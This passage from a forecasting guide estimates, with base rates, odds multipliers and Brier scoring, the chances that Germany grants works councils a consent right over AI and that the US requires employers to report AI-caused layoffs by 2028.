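The ratio of 1.5 is also a judgement, based on the nine rich countries outside the EU. Three of the four with strict AI rules are coordinated economies, compared with one of the other five, which gives a raw ratio of 0.75 / 0.20, or 3.75. That gap could easily be chance, and most of it comes from EU-style data protection law, so a forecaster can shrink the ratio by raising it to a power between 0, which ignores the evidence, and 1, which accepts it in full. A power of 0.3 turns 3.75 into about 1.5.

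A forecaster should adjust for regime type only when the base rate comes from other countries. A base rate taken from how often Germany has extended its works councils' rights already reflects the effect of German institutions, so raising the forecast because Germany is "coordinated" would count that effect twice.

The forecaster should then adjust the odds in the same way for pending bills and elections, and record the reason for each adjustment. Two adjustments that reflect the same fact, such as a bill's popularity and its many sponsors, should share one factor.

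### Why evidence from robots counts for less

The best evidence that German institutions protect workers from machines is that factory workers in regions with strong unions were more likely to keep their jobs when robots arrived. Read most favourably, this evidence multiplies the odds that unions matter by 1.5 to 2. AI differs from robots in several relevant ways, so the evidence deserves less weight in a forecast about AI. Half weight is a rough choice, and taking the square root of the multiplier to apply it gives 1.2 to 1.4. A forecaster who started at even odds would then be 55 to 59 per cent confident that unions matter, instead of 60 to 67 per cent.

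Robots took over tasks such as welding and packing, mostly in large factories, where German unions and works councils are strongest. AI mainly affects office and professional work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that about a third of jobs in rich countries have some exposure to generative AI, and that clerical jobs have the most. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas as saying of the November figures that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI when they cut jobs. Large German insurers usually have works councils, but small agencies and software firms usually don't.

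AI may also reduce employment by slowing hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the figures for young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, so it may have other economic causes.

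Most young Germans who missed out on factory jobs because of robots found work in services, including IT. AI can do part of that work too, so services may offer fewer alternative jobs this time, and works councils can do little for people whom firms never hire.

American layoff counts give a different impression. Challenger counted 142,393 job cuts blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These were 21 per cent of all the cuts it recorded, but less than 1 per cent of all American layoffs and dismissals, which total about 1.7 million in an ordinary month. Firms also choose which reason to announce, and some may prefer to mention AI than weak sales.

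AI is spreading faster than robots did. German firms took twenty years to install about 130,000 robots. In surveys by the ifo Institute, a research institute in Munich, the share of German firms using AI rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of American firms using AI rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. The two countries' surveys use different questions, so they can't show which country is ahead. The faster spread matters because Germany absorbed robots largely through retirement and reduced hiring of young people, which both take time.

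Germany also expects to run short of workers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Germany's AI rollout is being sold as a fix* that the country lacks hundreds of thousands of skilled workers a year, and that supporters of AI present it as a partial answer. One homebuilder used AI to cut invoice processing time from four working days to two without reorganising the firm. At a parliamentary discussion in September 2026, experts called AI a "job changer" and, for now, not a job killer (Deutscher Bundestag, *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“*, 2026).

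In 2025, however, 27 per cent of German firms told ifo they expected AI to cut jobs within five years, while about 5 per cent expected it to add them. Registered unemployment passed three million that summer, so a shortage of electricians can coincide with a surplus of office staff. On balance, the expected labour shortage should weaken demand for restrictions in Germany, but a few years of rising white-collar unemployment could reverse that.

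The discount also applies to evidence against regulation, such as a country's lack of limits on robots. Hospitals and town halls that use AI face less foreign competition than factories did, so that evidence is a weaker reason to forecast "no" than it first appears.

### A new right for German works councils

The German question counts only a new right of consent. It excludes rights to information or consultation, court rulings, and statutes that only implement EU law.

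The Works Constitution Act dates from 1972. Since then, two reforms have given works councils new rights of consent. The 2001 reform added group work and some training, and the 2021 reform added the terms of remote work. The 2021 rule on AI-written hiring guidelines doesn't count, because it applied an existing right to a new tool. Two reforms in 55 years is a rate of 0.036 a year. The period from December 2026 to the end of 2028 lasts 2.07 years, so the chance of at least one reform is

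1 − e^(−0.036 × 2.07) ≈ 0.07

This figure covers a new right of consent on any subject. If half of all new rights would now concern AI, which is a guess, the base rate for a right of consent on AI is about 3.6 per cent. The base rate depends heavily on the question's wording. Counting information and consultation rights as well would add a 1988 reform on new technology, making three reforms in 55 years. That gives 11 per cent before adjusting for the share of new rights that would concern AI.

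Some circumstances favour a new right. The Social Democrats are in the governing coalition, and its 2025 agreement promised to amend the Act to allow online works council elections. That bill could include an AI clause, which justifies multiplying the odds by perhaps 1.5. But the agreement didn't promise a new right of consent over AI, employers want to narrow the existing rights, and the union and employer federations have failed to agree on codetermination. Those facts justify multiplying the odds by about 0.7. The two adjustments nearly cancel, and the forecast is 4 per cent.

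Elections add little to this forecast because the next regular federal election is due in early 2029, just after the deadline. The current Bundestag will decide unless the coalition collapses.

If a government bill containing a consent right over AI reaches the Bundestag, the forecast should move above 50 per cent at once, regardless of the calculation above, because most government bills that get that far become law. The Bundestag publishes its bills in an online database, and a forecaster should search it before recording a number and every few months afterwards.

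### A federal duty to report AI layoffs

The question for the United States is whether a federal statute enacted by 31 December 2028 will require private employers to report layoffs that AI caused or helped to cause. A requirement to report to the government or to include a statement in a layoff notice would count. State laws, voluntary surveys and duties that fall only on federal agencies would not.

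Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would satisfy it.

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | Posts left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | listed companies, federal agencies and some other large companies | every quarter, layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI | included |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | employers making a mass layoff | whether AI was a factor | not included |
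| Great American AI Act (draft) | employers making a mass layoff who must already give notice | whether AI was a "substantial factor", which AI, and the estimated share of job losses | not included |

U.S. Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Warner, a Democrat, introduced the first of these, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, in November 2025. A House version followed in June 2026. The Senate bill is the only one of the three that would make employers count positions they decided not to fill because of AI, which matters if AI's main effect is slower hiring. It contains no penalty for failing to report.

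The PREPARE Act also has sponsors from both parties, but two of its Republican co-sponsors, Husted of Ohio and Marshall of Kansas, lost their seats in November (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026).

The third proposal would amend the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which makes employers with at least 100 employees give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers would also have to describe any retraining they had offered. The draft protects firms that estimate the share of job losses caused by AI in good faith, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers. The two lawmakers who mainly wrote the draft later introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which focuses on the largest developers, according to the Office of Congressman Jay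 Obernolte.

Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Supporters will have to introduce them again, but the new Congress will have almost the whole forecast period to act.

Roughly 2 per cent of the bills introduced in a recent Congress became law. If three proposals succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. That estimate is too high because their outcomes are not independent, but it is also too low because the 2 per cent excludes the small bills that Congress often folds into larger ones. A base rate of about 6 per cent is a reasonable start.

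Bipartisan support in both chambers might double the odds, and so might the election, in which Democrats won the House and the Senate. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so Democrats would still need at least four Republicans. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill on frontier AI early in 2027, which could include a rule on layoff notices.

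President Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Employers may also argue that nobody can reliably say which layoffs AI caused. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, raises the same doubt about the bills. Together these obstacles might multiply the odds by 0.8.

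The table sets out both forecasts. Every factor in it is illustrative.

| Step | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Regime type | × 1, already in the base rate | × 1, already in the base rate |
| Bills and proposals | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Election results | × 1, none due before 2029 | × 2 |
| Opposition | × 0.7 | × 0.8 |
| Forecast | 4% | 17% |

A second calculation checks the American estimate. Suppose a large AI law has a 40 per cent chance of passing by the end of 2028, and a 35 per cent chance of including a layoff duty if it passes. The chance of a duty through this law is then 14 per cent. If the law doesn't create one, a separate bill or an amendment to other legislation might have a 5 per cent chance of doing so, which adds 0.86 × 0.05, or about 4 percentage points. The total is about 18 per cent. The agreement between the two results is mildly reassuring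 at best, since the same person chose all the inputs.

The WARN Act is one close precedent. Congress passed it in 1988, when Democrats controlled both chambers and Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was president. Reagan had vetoed a trade bill containing a similar rule, but he let the separate act become law without his signature a few months before an election. So a liberal market economy can impose a duty of this kind under divided government, though one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

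State laws could make Congress more or less likely to act. New York has asked about AI on its layoff notices since 2025, and Connecticut since October 2026. California's governor signed a similar law in September that takes effect in July 2027. It keeps the existing thresholds, notice period and penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Companies facing several state forms may come to prefer a single federal one. But Giella reports that no employer cited AI on a New York notice in the first year, so opponents can argue that such rules produce little information. Supporters can reply that employers aren't answering honestly, since Challenger counted 142,393 cuts in the same economy.

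### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should record the question, the probability, the date and the reasons, and leave the entry unaltered. Later changes of mind get new entries. When the deadline passes, the Brier score measures the error:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Some authors add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

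If Congress passes the reporting duty, the 17 per cent forecast scores 0.83², or 0.69. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.17², or 0.03. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 17 per cent has an expected score of 0.141 if they report it and 0.153 if they report the bare 6 per cent. In general, if the true probability is q, the expected score from reporting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

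One question can't show whether regime type improves forecasts, because even a good forecast scores badly when an unlikely event happens. A forecaster could record two probabilities for each of many questions about coordinated economies, such as 15 per cent without the regime factor and 21 per cent with it. If two out of ten such events happen, the average scores are 0.163 without the factor and 0.160 with it, where lower is better. If only one happens, they are 0.093 and 0.102. Because these differences are so small, testing the factor would take many dozens of questions, preferably about different laws in different countries.

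### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat compensation as regulation. Several American bills respond to AI without restricting anyone who uses it. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Supporters say Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*). If Congress passed both, the United States would have a more generous welfare state but the same rules on using AI, so the layoff question would still resolve as "no".

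A reporting duty only barely counts as deployment regulation. It binds employers who use AI, but it wouldn't stop any of them from replacing staff. A forecaster who gets this question right has learned little about whether Congress would ban or limit an AI system.

The most likely mistake in a forecast for Germany is to count EU law as a national choice. From 2 December 2027, within the forecast period, the AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives about high-risk systems. Germany must also write the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law, including its duty to consult workers' representatives about automated management. Journalists may call either duty a new German right over AI, but neither should settle the question as "yes", because both would apply in Ireland too. If German lawmakers added a right of consent, which the directive doesn't require, that addition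 would count.

The third error is to explain the result afterwards with whichever typology fits. Suppose the United States imposes a reporting duty and Germany does nothing. Someone using Hall and Soskice's typology could say that American workers need a statute to get information that German works councils already collect. If Germany acts and the United States doesn't, the same person could say that coordinated economies protect workers and liberal ones leave them to the market. No outcome would then count against the theory. Switching to Esping-Andersen's welfare regimes when firm coordination doesn't fit the result makes it easier still to explain any outcome.

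The remedy is to write down what the typology predicts before the result is known. In the common reading of Hall and Soskice's types, Germany is more likely than the United States to add a binding rule on workplace AI. The forecasts above give Germany a 4 per cent chance and the United States 17 per cent, mainly because German works councils already have strong rights and Congress has three proposals it could revive. If Germany acts by the end of 2028 and the United States doesn't, that will be some evidence for the common reading, and the two forecasts will have an average Brier score of about 0.48.
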